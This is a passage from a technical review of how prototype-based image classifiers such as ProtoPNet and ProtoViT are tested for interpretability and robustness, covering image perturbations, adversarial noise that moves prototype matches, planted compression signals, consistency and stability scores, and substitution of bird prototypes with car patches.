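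One could instead match the strengths of the changes by asking people which ones they find equally noticeable. A low score for hue would then mean that the network responds less to a hue change than to other changes people find just as noticeable. This comes closer to testing whether the network and its users attend to the same things.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) showed the same modified pictures to people and to ordinary classifiers. They removed color by converting pictures to gray, reduced texture with a smoothing filter, and disrupted shape by cutting pictures into tiles and shuffling them. Twenty participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The researchers then divided accuracy on the modified pictures by accuracy on the originals.

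A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 83% when images were cut into a 3 by 3 grid and the tiles shuffled. With a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up an object's parts as well as its outline, it kept only 28%, whereas people kept 76%. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62%. The same change can therefore reduce a network's accuracy much more than people's, and the size of the gap depends on training. Burgert and colleagues also found that shape mattered most for everyday photographs, color for medical images and texture for satellite and aerial images. Importance scores from a bird model are therefore a poor guide to what a model of medical scans matches on.

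Even this design leaves the strengths of different changes unmatched, and matching them can reverse the result. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that accuracy falls for two reasons, which a simple comparison mixes up. The network may rely on the property, or the change may have destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the categories. They estimate this second effect with a scale that does not involve the networks under test:

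1. A fixed formula describes each of 800 unmodified pictures by its fine and coarse patterns in 21 regions.
2. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, finds the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories.
3. For each set of pictures, the program divides the scatter between categories by the scatter within them. With J for this ratio, the damage done by a change is 1 − J(changed) / J(unmodified).

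Damage of zero means the categories are as easy to separate as they were in the unaltered pictures. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to reduce texture and bent them on a grid to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They then compared blurred and bent pictures with similar damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy on the blurred pictures, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues, who did not match the damage, had concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

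The matching alone may not explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffled tiles with a bent grid. Their scale involves no human judgments, and its statistical method finds its combinations on the same 800 pictures that serve as the unmodified reference. The method therefore probably overstates how well those pictures separate, so any change that moves them will look damaging. Still, the disagreement shows how much a statement such as "this prototype depends more on shape than on texture" can be affected by which changes are used and how strong they are. This is part of why researchers still argue over the 2019 finding that ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture.

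### Changes that affect more than one property

The importance scores treat the five properties as separate, but a change to one usually affects others. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that denoising might alter shape slightly and leave the extent of such interactions to later work. Burgert and colleagues measured them on 800 ImageNet pictures. They used two measures of fine detail for texture and two measures of how well edges survive for shape, and scaled each so that an unmodified picture scores 1:

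| Change | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local means denoising | 0.706 | 0.797 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| Median filter | 0.357 | 0.506 |
| Box blur | 0.193 | 0.363 |
| Shuffled 6 by 6 tiles | 1.000 | 0.176 |

Non-local means denoising, the filter that Nauta and colleagues used, removed 29% of the texture and 20% of the shape, so a drop in similarity after denoising could come partly from softer outlines. Burgert and colleagues used a filter strength of 20, compared with 4 in the ProtoPNet experiment, where the filter presumably removed less shape but also less texture. The bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while preserving edges, removed far more texture for the same loss of shape and would be the better choice.

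Changing an image's shape can also alter its texture. The bent grid that Jiang and colleagues used, which resembles the sine-wave warp, left only about 81% of the fine detail. They also point out a flaw in the edge measures, which fell sharply when they moved a whole picture sideways by five pixels, although the object kept its shape. The edge measures are therefore more reliable for filters, which leave the outlines in place, than for warps.

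Color is easier to isolate. Conversion to gray left all four measures at 0.994 or higher. This is one reason to separate color inside the network, as the later prototype network LucidPPN does. Changing the hue isolates color less well than converting to gray, because colors with the same saturation and intensity can differ in how bright they look. Pure yellow has a gray value of about 226 out of 255, and a shift by a tenth of the color circle turns it into a yellowish green with a gray value of about 180. On a bird with a yellow breast and white wing bars, the shift also increases the contrast between the two, so a drop in score might come from the change in hue or the change in contrast.

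Nauta and colleagues name PyTorch's *ColorJitter* as the color function. According to its documentation, a single number sets a range from which the function draws a factor at random. A value of 0.45 for contrast gives factors from 0.55 to 1.45, so about half of the photographs would gain contrast. To lower contrast every time, the user has to pass a pair of limits below 1. With a single number, the score would measure sensitivity to contrast changes in either direction, not only to the described reduction.

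Changing one property at a time can also miss a property that matters. Suppose a prototype matches a bird's head because of both its red color and its stripes, and either one is enough for a high score. The score would stay high if a program changed only the hue or smoothed away only the stripes. Both properties would seem unimportant, although the match depends on having at least one of them. To detect this, the program would have to change two properties together, which adds ten combinations to the five single changes. The original method already needs six passes through the network for each photograph, which Nauta and colleagues list as a limitation.

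A drop in the score may not come from the displayed patch. The program changes the whole photograph, and Sacha and colleagues showed that pixels outside the patch also affect the score. If a change of hue lowers the score for a woodpecker's head, the cause may be the new color of the head or of the trunk beside it. A program could separate the two by changing hue only inside or only outside the patch.

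Finally, a purple blue jay or a bird with wavy outlines is unlike anything in the training photographs. A score may fall because the picture is unfamiliar to the network, even if the changed property contributed little to the original match. The latent shift for ProtoPNet was small (0.0002), so this is less of a concern than it would be with drastic changes, but that figure is an average, and a few photographs may have shifted much more.

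### Removing concepts from the vector

A newer approach changes the picture's vector instead of the picture itself. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. Each direction is a concept. To remove a concept with direction v from a picture's vector a, the program computes a − u·v, where u is the amount of the concept in a.

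To explain why two pictures have a high similarity f, the program removes one concept c from each picture in turn and adds up the two drops:

importance of c = [f(a₁, a₂) − f(a₁ without c, a₂)] + [f(a₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂ without c)].

The result is the same whichever picture comes first. In an invented example, two concepts, stripes and neckline, are at right angles and have length 1. One shirt's vector contains 3 units of stripes and 1 of neckline, and the other's contains 2 of each. With the dot product as the similarity, the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Removing stripes from either shirt lowers the score by 6, and removing the neckline lowers it by 2. Adding the drops for both shirts gives importances of 12 and 4, which total 16, twice the similarity. Roberts and colleagues prove that the importances always add up to twice the dot product if the dictionary rebuilds the vectors exactly. The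 drops that Nauta and colleagues record don't have this property, so five of them cannot be read as shares of the score.

Roberts and colleagues applied the method to photographs of clothing, using 1,500 concepts and the self-supervised backbone DINOv3. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important concept was one whose strongest examples all showed stripes. Others corresponded to the neckline and the pattern of the shirt. One seemed to reflect the contrast between the garment and its background rather than the clothes themselves. An analysis limited to a fixed list of five properties would not have tested for it. The method can also average the importances over all pairs in a group of pictures to explain why a cluster formed.

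The main argument for changing the vector instead of the pixels is that it produces fewer unnatural inputs. To test this, Roberts and colleagues made collages of four small pictures, such as a truck, a bird, a car and a ship. They removed one picture from each collage, either by subtracting its concept from the vector or by changing its quarter of the collage in one of six ways: filling it with black, white, gray, random pixels or its average color, or blurring it heavily. They then measured how far each resulting vector was from its nearest neighbors among ordinary collages, where a higher score means a less typical vector.

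| Backbone | Concept removed | Pixel change with the lowest score | Pixel change with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| DINOv2 | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.71 |
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 2.08 |
| SigLIP | 1.08 | 1.39 | 2.55 |
| ViT | 0.76 | 1.22 | 1.52 |

Concept removal produced the vectors closest to ordinary ones with every backbone, though on the clothing photographs it did so, on average, only with dictionaries of about 200 concepts or more. All six pixel changes destroy a quarter of the picture, and none resembles a mild shift in hue or contrast. The results are a good reason to avoid covering parts of a picture, but they do not show that the modified birds in the ProtoPNet experiment were unnatural.

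In a second test, Roberts and colleagues checked whether the similarity of two pictures can be predicted from the importances. They drew 3,000 pairs of pictures, fitted a linear regression to 80% of them and predicted the similarity of the rest. With 1,500 concepts, R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, averaged 0.94 for cosine similarity and 0.87 for Euclidean distance. Importances from blurring parts of the pictures gave 0.73 and 0.82. For the dot product, however, the importances add up to twice the similarity by construction, so a regression that halves the sum would be exact. A high R² is therefore mostly evidence that the dictionary rebuilds the vectors well.

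R² for cosine similarity fell from 0.97 with 1,000 concepts to −14.81 with 2,000, far worse than always guessing the average. This is probably because the regression had to estimate 2,000 weights from 2,400 pairs. The drop shows that this test depends on the number of pairs as well as on the quality of the explanation, and it is not a reason to distrust larger dictionaries.

Changing the vector does not remove interactions between properties either. For example, two collages shared two pictures, but one also contained a truck and the other a car. Removing the truck concept lowered their similarity because the concept included wheels and windows, which cars also have. Roberts and colleagues attribute part of this overlap to the collage dictionary having only ten concepts, but they expect overlap in realistic settings too. They also note that recent research disputes the method's assumption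 that vectors are sums of separate directions.

The two methods also differ in where their concepts come from. Nauta and colleagues start from properties that people already have words for, so they can test directly whether a match depends on hue. Roberts and colleagues get their concepts from the dictionary, and one of these corresponds to long-sleeved striped shirts, which combines a shape with a texture. Nothing in their method ensures that any concept isolates hue, so it may not directly explain why a green patch matches a brown one. The method has also been tried only on vectors for whole pictures, and a version for prototype networks would need a dictionary of latent patches.

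Users also have to work out what each concept means from the few image crops that contain it most strongly. The backbone groups these crops, and people can understand the concept only if the crops look alike to them in some recognizable way. The low ratings that Pardyl and colleagues collected on PartImageNet suggest that people often do not see such a likeness. Roberts and colleagues did not ask people to judge their concepts, but they suggest user studies of how well the explanations agree with human judgments of similarity.

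## Changing an image slightly to break a match

Recoloring a blue bird purple should lower its similarity to a blue prototype, but an explanation by resemblance is harder to defend if a match breaks while the photograph looks the same. Hoffmann and colleagues broke ProtoPNet's matches in this way with noise computed to mislead a particular network and with ordinary JPEG compression. The noise produced false matches and the compression produced missed matches, so ProtoPNet violated both halves of the two-way condition.

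### Moving a head prototype to the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 with three backbones, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. They took a test photograph that the network labeled correctly and one of its highest-scoring prototypes, for example a head prototype that matched the bird's head. A program searched for a small change to the photograph that would raise this prototype's score on the stomach and lower it on the head.

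Let x be the photograph, δ the noise, and g(x) the prototype's map of 49 scores, one for each position on the grid. S is the set of positions where the prototype originally matched, and T is the set of positions to which the match should move. The program solves

maximize [mean of g(x + δ) over T] − [mean of g(x + δ) over S], subject to |δ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value.

No pixel value may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels, about 3% of the range. Each of the search's 40 steps shifts the pixel values by 2 levels in the direction that increases the objective, then trims any total change above 8 levels back to 8. Attackers normally use this procedure, called projected gradient descent, to make a model predict the wrong label. Hoffmann and colleagues left the label out of the objective and added noise only to the regions that matter for the two scores.

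In the examples, the noise is hard to see and the network still labeled every photograph correctly. But it matched the head prototype to the stomach, in one case with a higher score than the head received in the original photograph. The label can stay the same because only a prototype's highest score counts, wherever it occurs in the photograph. A head prototype that scores 5 on the stomach adds exactly as much to the species' total as one that scores 5 on the head, even though the match no longer makes sense as an explanation.

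To measure how often the attack works, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 200 correctly labeled test photographs for each network and took the five highest-scoring prototypes for each photograph. They then tried to move each prototype's match to another position. An attempt succeeded if the prototype then scored higher at the new position than at the old one, and a photograph counted as a success if at least one of its five attempts succeeded. They ran the same test on adversarially trained networks.

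| Backbone and training | Accuracy | Accuracy when noise targets the label | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The last column can overstate how easily any single match moves, because it counts a photograph as a success if just one of its five matches moved. If 34.0% of photographs have at least one moved match, then between 6.8% (one match in each of those photographs) and 34.0% (all five) of individual matches moved. For the standard ResNet-18, the range is about 20% to 99.5%. Some successes may also be short moves, such as from the eye to the beak, because the target could be any other position, including one next to the original.

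Adversarial training was designed to protect labels, but it also made the matches harder to move. It lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points with either backbone, leaving a model that mislabels more than four birds in ten. Each network was tested on photographs that it had labeled correctly. The adversarially trained networks may therefore have been tested on easier birds, so the comparison between the two kinds of training is not quite equal.

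These rates do not estimate how often false matches occur in practice, because the search needs the network's weights and 40 rounds of calculation for each attempt, and camera noise does not follow a network's weaknesses. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising", since researchers already knew that such noise can change labels. But the experiment shows that a high similarity score alone does not guarantee that two image parts look alike, because changing almost any ordinary photograph by a few brightness levels can produce a nonsensical match with a high score. A user would notice this error at once in bird images. Hoffmann and colleagues are more concerned about medical images, where few people can tell at a glance that a match makes no sense.

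### Compression as a hidden class signal

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and at low quality it leaves artifacts that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species, out of 200, at 20% quality and left the rest unchanged. They then trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. A dataset could have the same difference in compression by accident if photographs of different species came from different sources.

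The researchers tested the network on photographs of the species whose training images had been compressed. They compressed these photographs in the same way and kept those that the network labeled correctly. They noted the highest-scoring prototype for each one, then gave the network the uncompressed original and recorded the same prototype's score. In the published examples, the score fell sharply although the two versions look almost identical.

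The scores did not all shrink by the same proportion, either. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the 75 highest-scoring prototypes for one photograph per backbone, and the top few for the compressed version were generally not the top few for the original. A user who looked up the same bird twice, once from each file, would therefore see different prototypes. Three photographs are too few to show how common this is, but the accuracy figures cover the whole test set:

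| Backbone | Standard training, original test photographs | Half the species compressed in training, same species compressed in test | Half the species compressed in training, original test photographs | Random compression in training, half the species compressed in test | Random compression in training, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% | 74.70% | 76.32% |
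| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% | 76.58% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% | 74.59% | 76.30% |

The networks trained on the mixture did better than standard ones as long as the test photographs had the same compression pattern. This is probably because they could use the compression to identify which half of the species a bird belonged to, which left 100 candidates instead of 200.

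Without the compression, ResNet-18's accuracy fell 35 points. The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 compressed species, which make up about half of the test set, so accuracy on those photographs must have fallen by roughly 71 points. If the network was equally accurate on both halves to begin with, it went from labeling about 80% of those photographs correctly to fewer than 10%.

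Hoffmann and colleagues had planted compression artifacts that perfectly separated half of the species from the other half. Training on labels rewards a network for using any such signal, so the network was working as trained. The fault lies in the explanation. After projection, a prototype for a compressed species is a patch from a compressed photograph, and the user sees one bird's head beside another. The artifacts are in the picture, but nothing indicates that they contributed to the match. The importance scores that Nauta and colleagues developed for five properties, including hue, shape and texture, would not reveal the role of compression either, unless someone added it as a sixth.

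The JPEG experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is weaker evidence about ordinary fragility than it may seem, because the compression signal was planted and the networks had learned to treat it as a mark of certain species. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), a guide to testing prototype networks, summarizes the experiment by reporting that ProtoPNet gives drastically lower scores to images altered by compression or noise, but in the JPEG experiment the scores fell when compression was removed. Hoffmann and colleagues did not report what compression does to a network trained only on clean photographs. DINOv2, which had no such signal to learn, lost little accuracy to JPEG compression in a test by Pulfer and colleagues.

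As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks in which every photograph had a 50% chance of compression at 20% quality, regardless of species, so that compression carried no information about the species. On the original test photographs, accuracy stayed within two points of standard training for all three backbones, and it was only one to two points lower when half of the species were compressed. The scores of the top prototypes still changed somewhat between the two versions of a photograph, but much less than before.

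The Co-12 guide recommends including in training whatever image variations are likely in the intended use. This is sensible, but it works only for variations that the developer has thought of, and the harmful ones are often not among them. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound images would have similar effects. They also mention lighting, camera type, zoom and motion blur as sources of variation, but they tested none of these.

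### Consistency and stability scores

A few striking examples cannot show whether one prototype network is more fragile than another. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two scores for this comparison in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, which a program can compute for any such network. They consider human studies like HIVE laborious and subjective, so they used the part labels in CUB-200-2011 instead. These labels mark the location of up to 15 parts, such as the back, breast, eye and leg, as points in each photograph.

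For a given prototype and photograph, the program enlarges the similarity map to the size of the photograph and centers a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the map's highest point. It then lists the labeled parts inside the box. Both scores compare these lists across the test photographs of the prototype's species.

- **Consistency.** For each of the 15 parts, the program computes the share of photographs in which the part is on the list. The prototype is consistent if the largest of these shares is at least 0.8. The network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.
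- **Stability.** The program adds noise to each photograph and makes a new list. The prototype's stability is the share of photographs in which the old and new lists are identical, and the network's stability score is the average over all prototypes.

An invented example with four photographs shows how one prototype would fare:

| Photograph | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after noise | Counts as stable |
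|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crown, eye, beak | Crown, eye, beak | Yes |
| B | Crown, eye, beak | Crown, eye | No |
| C | Crown, eye | Belly | No |
| D | None | None | Yes |

This prototype's stability is 50%. The crown and the eye are each on the original list in three of four photographs (0.75), so the prototype narrowly fails the consistency test.

Huang and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. If they added it to pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical change is 51 brightness levels, which is visible as heavy grain. If they added it after the usual rescaling of a network's input, the typical change is only about 11 levels. They also tested noise computed to disturb the prototypes' score maps, which is closer to the attack by Hoffmann and colleagues, and report that the results agreed with those for random noise.

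On five backbones, between 15.1% and 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, so most of them matched different parts in different photographs of the same species. One prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo, for instance, variously matched the wing, the belly and the feet. ProtoPNet's stability was between 53.8% and 60.4%, so noise changed the list of parts in about 40% to 46% of cases.

Huang and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally score higher on both measures, and they conclude that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. Their results include exceptions. A combination of several ProtoPNets reached 84.8% accuracy with only 23.9% consistency, while a single Deformable ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone reached 81.1% accuracy with 39.9% consistency.

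### What the scores leave out

A low consistency score means that a prototype matches different parts in different photographs, such as the head in one and the feet in the next. Such a prototype cannot stand for a typical part, whatever people think of the individual matches. A high score is much less informative, because a part label records which part lies in the box but not how it looks, so a red crown and a brown crown count as the same part.

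Networks also rank differently by consistency than by human judgment. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPool's consistency was 32.4% and ProtoPNet's was 15.1%, yet workers in the study by Davoodi and colleagues accepted a larger share of ProtoPNet's matches. The two studies used different backbones, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no reason to substitute consistency for human judgment. Both scores also use only photographs of the prototype's own species. Nauta and colleagues examined a green catbird prototype that matched brown birds of other species, and such matches would not lower either score.

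Stability has a different limitation, because it measures where a match falls but not how strong it is. A prototype whose score drops from 6 to 1 still counts as perfectly stable if its highest point stays on the head. The test is therefore suited to detecting the head-on-stomach problem but could miss what happened in the JPEG experiment, where the scores fell and other prototypes took the top places. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes representational instability as one of the most critical limitations of prototype networks. It reports changes in both the strength and the location of a match, using measures from the attack by Sacha and colleagues.

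Comparing lists also has odd effects. In photograph B of the example, the match counts as unstable because the beak dropped off the list, even though the box may have moved by only a few pixels. In photograph D, the match may have jumped from the sky to a branch, but it counts as stable because both lists are empty. The box is also large, covering about a tenth of a 224 by 224 photograph and five times the area of the 32 by 32 square that a latent patch nominally represents. A box near a small bird's head can therefore take in several parts at once and make a prototype look more consistent than it is.

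*Tell me why* criticizes the scores for relying on points and fixed boxes and for considering only the highest-scoring patch. It recomputes them on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with exact outlines of five parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, four recent prototype networks all scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on stability, so this version of the test hardly distinguishes between them. Their consistency ranged over the whole scale:

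| Network | Consistency | Stability | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Target sensitivity measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that distinguish one class from another. PIP-Net scores perfectly on consistency and stability but gets the worst possible score on target sensitivity. So its prototypes reliably stay on the same parts but don't show which parts decide between classes.

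ProtoViT's consistency of 0.00 and stability of 0.98 may be partly an artifact. In this version, a part goes on a prototype's list only if the prototype's weighted score there exceeds 0.1, and ProtoViT uses an average of 504 prototypes per prediction. If many of them contribute too little to reach that threshold, their lists are empty both with and without noise, so they count as stable but never as consistent.

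Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (2025) reports a consistency of about 93 and a stability of about 46 on CUB-200-2011 for a ResNet-50 network that uses plain Euclidean distance. Huang and colleagues, using a ResNet-50 also trained on iNaturalist photographs, measured a consistency of 34.6 for ProtoPool and 56.9 for their own network. The distance formula is unlikely to explain this gap, because changing it within the 2025 paper moves consistency by less than one point. The test settings probably differ. Developers can therefore use the scores to compare versions of a network within one set of experiments, but scores from other papers are a weak basis for comparison.

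### Training prototypes to withstand noise

Huang and colleagues raised both scores without using noise in training, by making two changes to an improved ProtoPNet. The first is a penalty that keeps the last layer's grid arranged like an early layer's, because early layers preserve more information about where things are in the picture. The second lets each prototype add only to its own species' total. In the original ProtoPNet, a prototype of the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of the field sparrow, which pushes the prototype toward other cues. With ResNet-34, the two changes together raised consistency from 52.9% to 70.6% and stability from 66.3% to 72.1%.

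*PINet* (Shin, Bae and colleagues, 2026) prepares its prototypes for degraded images during training. The network processes each photograph together with an empty image. After the first layer, a mask keeps the empty image's values only at positions where the photograph produced a positive response. The resulting features show roughly where the bird is but contain no detail about it. A second set of prototypes learns to classify from these rough features. Additional penalties keep the ordinary prototypes close to the second set and keep the relations between image positions similar for the photograph and the empty image. The rough features are meant to stand in for a noisy photograph, so that the network doesn't have to be trained on every possible kind of noise. Without the mask, accuracy with ResNet-34 fell from 85.1% to 53.6%.

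A method that involves no noise in training, and no new training of the network at all, does about as well on stability. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, take an ordinary trained classifier and split the vector of weights that it uses for each species into three prototypes that add up to the original vector. The predictions stay exactly those of the ordinary classifier. The scores below are percentages for ResNet-34 on CUB-200-2011, and the noisy columns use random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2:

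| Network | Consistency | Consistency, noisy photographs | Stability | Accuracy | Accuracy, noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | – | 21.6 | 70.1 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 69.4 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 80.3 | 72.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | – | 57.0 | 81.1 | – |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 30.1 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 72.8 |
| Network by Huang and colleagues | 70.6 | 36.2 | 72.1 | 84.0 | 74.9 |
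| Prototypes by Tan and colleagues | 62.3 | – | 79.5 | 82.3 | – |
| PINet | 70.9 | 52.1 | 76.1 | 85.1 | 80.4 |

PINet is about as consistent as the network by Huang and colleagues on clean photographs. With noise, PINet keeps almost three quarters of its consistency, while the older network keeps about half. The prototypes by Tan and colleagues have higher stability scores than PINet's with ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 (82.8% against 73.6%) and DenseNet-161 (80.7% against 76.3%), but a much lower one with VGG-19 (56.9% against 77.9%). Shin and colleagues do not include Tan's prototypes in their comparison. The choice of backbone evidently affects stability as much as training aimed at noise does.

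PINet was tested only with random noise, so an attacker might still be able to move a head prototype to the stomach. There is some reason to doubt that resistance to random noise carries over to attacks, because in the metamer experiments by Feather and colleagues, random pixel changes in training did not bring the benefit that adversarial training did. Shin and colleagues could report only accuracy on Stanford Cars, which has no part labels. With noisy photographs and a ResNet-34 backbone, PINet's accuracy there was 88.9%, compared with 80.2% for ProtoPNet.

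The closest later counterpart to the head-on-stomach attack targets a model that classifies bird sounds. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) attacked AudioProtoPNet, which turns a recording into a picture of its frequencies over time and compares parts of that picture with prototypes. Their attack changes the picture slightly so that at least one latent patch comes close to a chosen prototype. They also compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training, one using changes that cause wrong labels and the other using changes that move the latent vectors.

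Training against wrong labels protected the prototypes well. At an attack strength of 0.1, the model's score on a combined robustness measure rose from 0.27 to 0.65. A separate test measured how much classification performance survived an attack that pushed all latent patches away from their original vectors, with 1 meaning no loss. At strength 0.05, the result was 0.02 after ordinary training, 0.09 after training against moved vectors and 0.56 after training against wrong labels. Surprisingly, training against moved vectors preserved less performance than training against wrong labels, even though the attack moved the vectors. When the attack targeted the label itself, the result fell below 0.01 for every model at strengths of 0.05 and above.

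Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Hoffmann and colleagues' ProtoPNets on unaltered images, but it improved AudioProtoPNet's performance on unaltered recordings. Averaged over seven test sets, mean average precision per species (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.38 to 0.42. Heinrich and colleagues used a more elaborate form of adversarial training, which could account for part of the difference, but the data could account for more. Their models learned from recordings focused on single birds and were tested on recordings from fixed microphones, with wind, traffic and overlapping calls. The benefit of adversarial training tended to be larger where training and test recordings differed more. The training and test photographs in CUB-200-2011 come from the same collection, so adversarial training might still lower a ProtoPNet's accuracy on bird photographs.

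Other researchers look for a mathematical guarantee. A classifier that assigns an input to the nearest of several stored vectors has one, because its label cannot change until the input has moved a certain distance. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, point out that adding a backbone removes this guarantee, since the backbone can turn a tiny change in the picture into a large change in latent space. They therefore limit how much the backbone magnifies changes. Let L be the local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the backbone magnifies a small change near a given picture. They prove that if no latent change smaller than ε alters the label, no change to the picture smaller than ε/L does either. For example, if ε is 0.5 and L is 10, no change to the picture smaller than 0.05 alters the label.

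Computing L exactly is impractical for large networks, so Khan and colleagues approximate the limit during training. They add random noise to each training picture and penalize the network whenever the latent vector moves more than L times as far as the picture. This takes much less computation than adversarial training. On handwritten digits, their model kept about 52.9% accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel value by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the accuracy of all models without the limit essentially collapsed. Because the training checks only sampled points, some violations remain, and the researchers describe the robustness as empirical rather than guaranteed.

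Work on robust prototypes mostly measures whether the predicted label stays the same. Khan and colleagues do this, as does *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), which reports accuracy under several attacks on small pictures of everyday objects. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) proves a lower bound on the robustness of a correctly classified sample, which also concerns the label. Such a test would have missed the head-on-stomach problem, because those photographs kept their labels.

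Limiting how much the network stretches small changes to the image could in principle protect the match as well. If noise moves no latent patch by more than r, then no distance between a patch and a prototype changes by more than r. The best match therefore stays in the same place if every other position is more than 2r farther from the prototype. Suppose the head is 0.14 from the prototype, which corresponds to a ProtoPNet score of about 4, and the next closest position, the stomach, is 1 away. The match is then safe if r is below 0.43.

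Noise of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 color photograph has a total length of about 12.2, so L would have to be below about 0.035. Two unrelated photographs with a typical difference of 0.25 per pixel value are about 97 apart, and their latent patches could still lie up to 3.4 apart under this limit, which leaves room to distinguish a woodpecker from a pelican. Photographs of two sparrow species in the same pose differ much less in their pixels, so the limit would force their latent patches closer together and make the species harder to tell apart.

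## Classifying birds with pictures of cars as prototypes

Noise and compression break matches by changing the photograph, whereas Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes. They replaced every prototype in trained bird classifiers with patches from a photograph of a car, then retrained the last layer. The best altered model still classified 85.7% of the test photographs correctly by species, compared with 87.2% when its prototypes showed birds.

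Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable by design. Their experiment establishes that a network can classify birds accurately while its prototypes show things unrelated to birds, but it is much weaker evidence about unaltered networks.

### From a bird's eye to a headlight

The altered classifiers were ProtoViTs, a type of prototype network that Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. The backbone is a vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into small squares and computes a vector for each square using information from the whole photograph. Each species has ten prototypes, as in ProtoPNet, but a ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four vectors that represent neighboring squares.

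To score a prototype, the program finds the prototype vector and latent patch with the highest cosine similarity and sets both aside. It then looks for the next pair near the last one. After four pairs it adds up the cosines, so the score runs from −4 to 4.

ProtoViT's training includes projection, followed by retraining of the last layer. Like Chen and colleagues, Ma and colleagues let a prototype move only to a latent patch from its own species. They argue that without projection, a prototype is an arbitrary vector that could be very far from even the closest image patch. Projection guarantees that every prototype has a picture, but the picture comes from whatever photographs the developer supplies.

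Baniecki and Biecek supplied the 8,144 training photographs of Stanford Cars. Suppose one prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, shows the area around the bird's eye. The substitution works as follows:

1. The program runs every car photograph through the backbone, which has learned to tell birds apart.
2. In each car photograph, it finds the latent patches that best match the prototype's four vectors and records their score.
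3. It selects the car photograph with the highest score. Say the matching patches show a headlight.
4. It overwrites the prototype's vectors with those of the headlight. The model now compares birds with the headlight, and the user sees the headlight as the prototype.

The program does this for all 2,000 prototypes. Ten more passes through the bird photographs then adjust the weights that connect prototypes to species.

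In one published example, the altered model correctly labeled a least auklet. The match that contributed most, between the bird's eye and a headlight, scored 3.23 out of 4, an average cosine of about 0.81. Whether that is high depends on how similar unrelated patches are in this latent space and on what an ordinary bird prototype would have scored.

### Accuracy with each set of prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek also tried a simpler method, which swaps in the car photographs at the projection step of ordinary training. Since projection is limited to images from each prototype's own species, they assigned the car photographs to bird species at random. This left only about 41 candidate photographs for each prototype.

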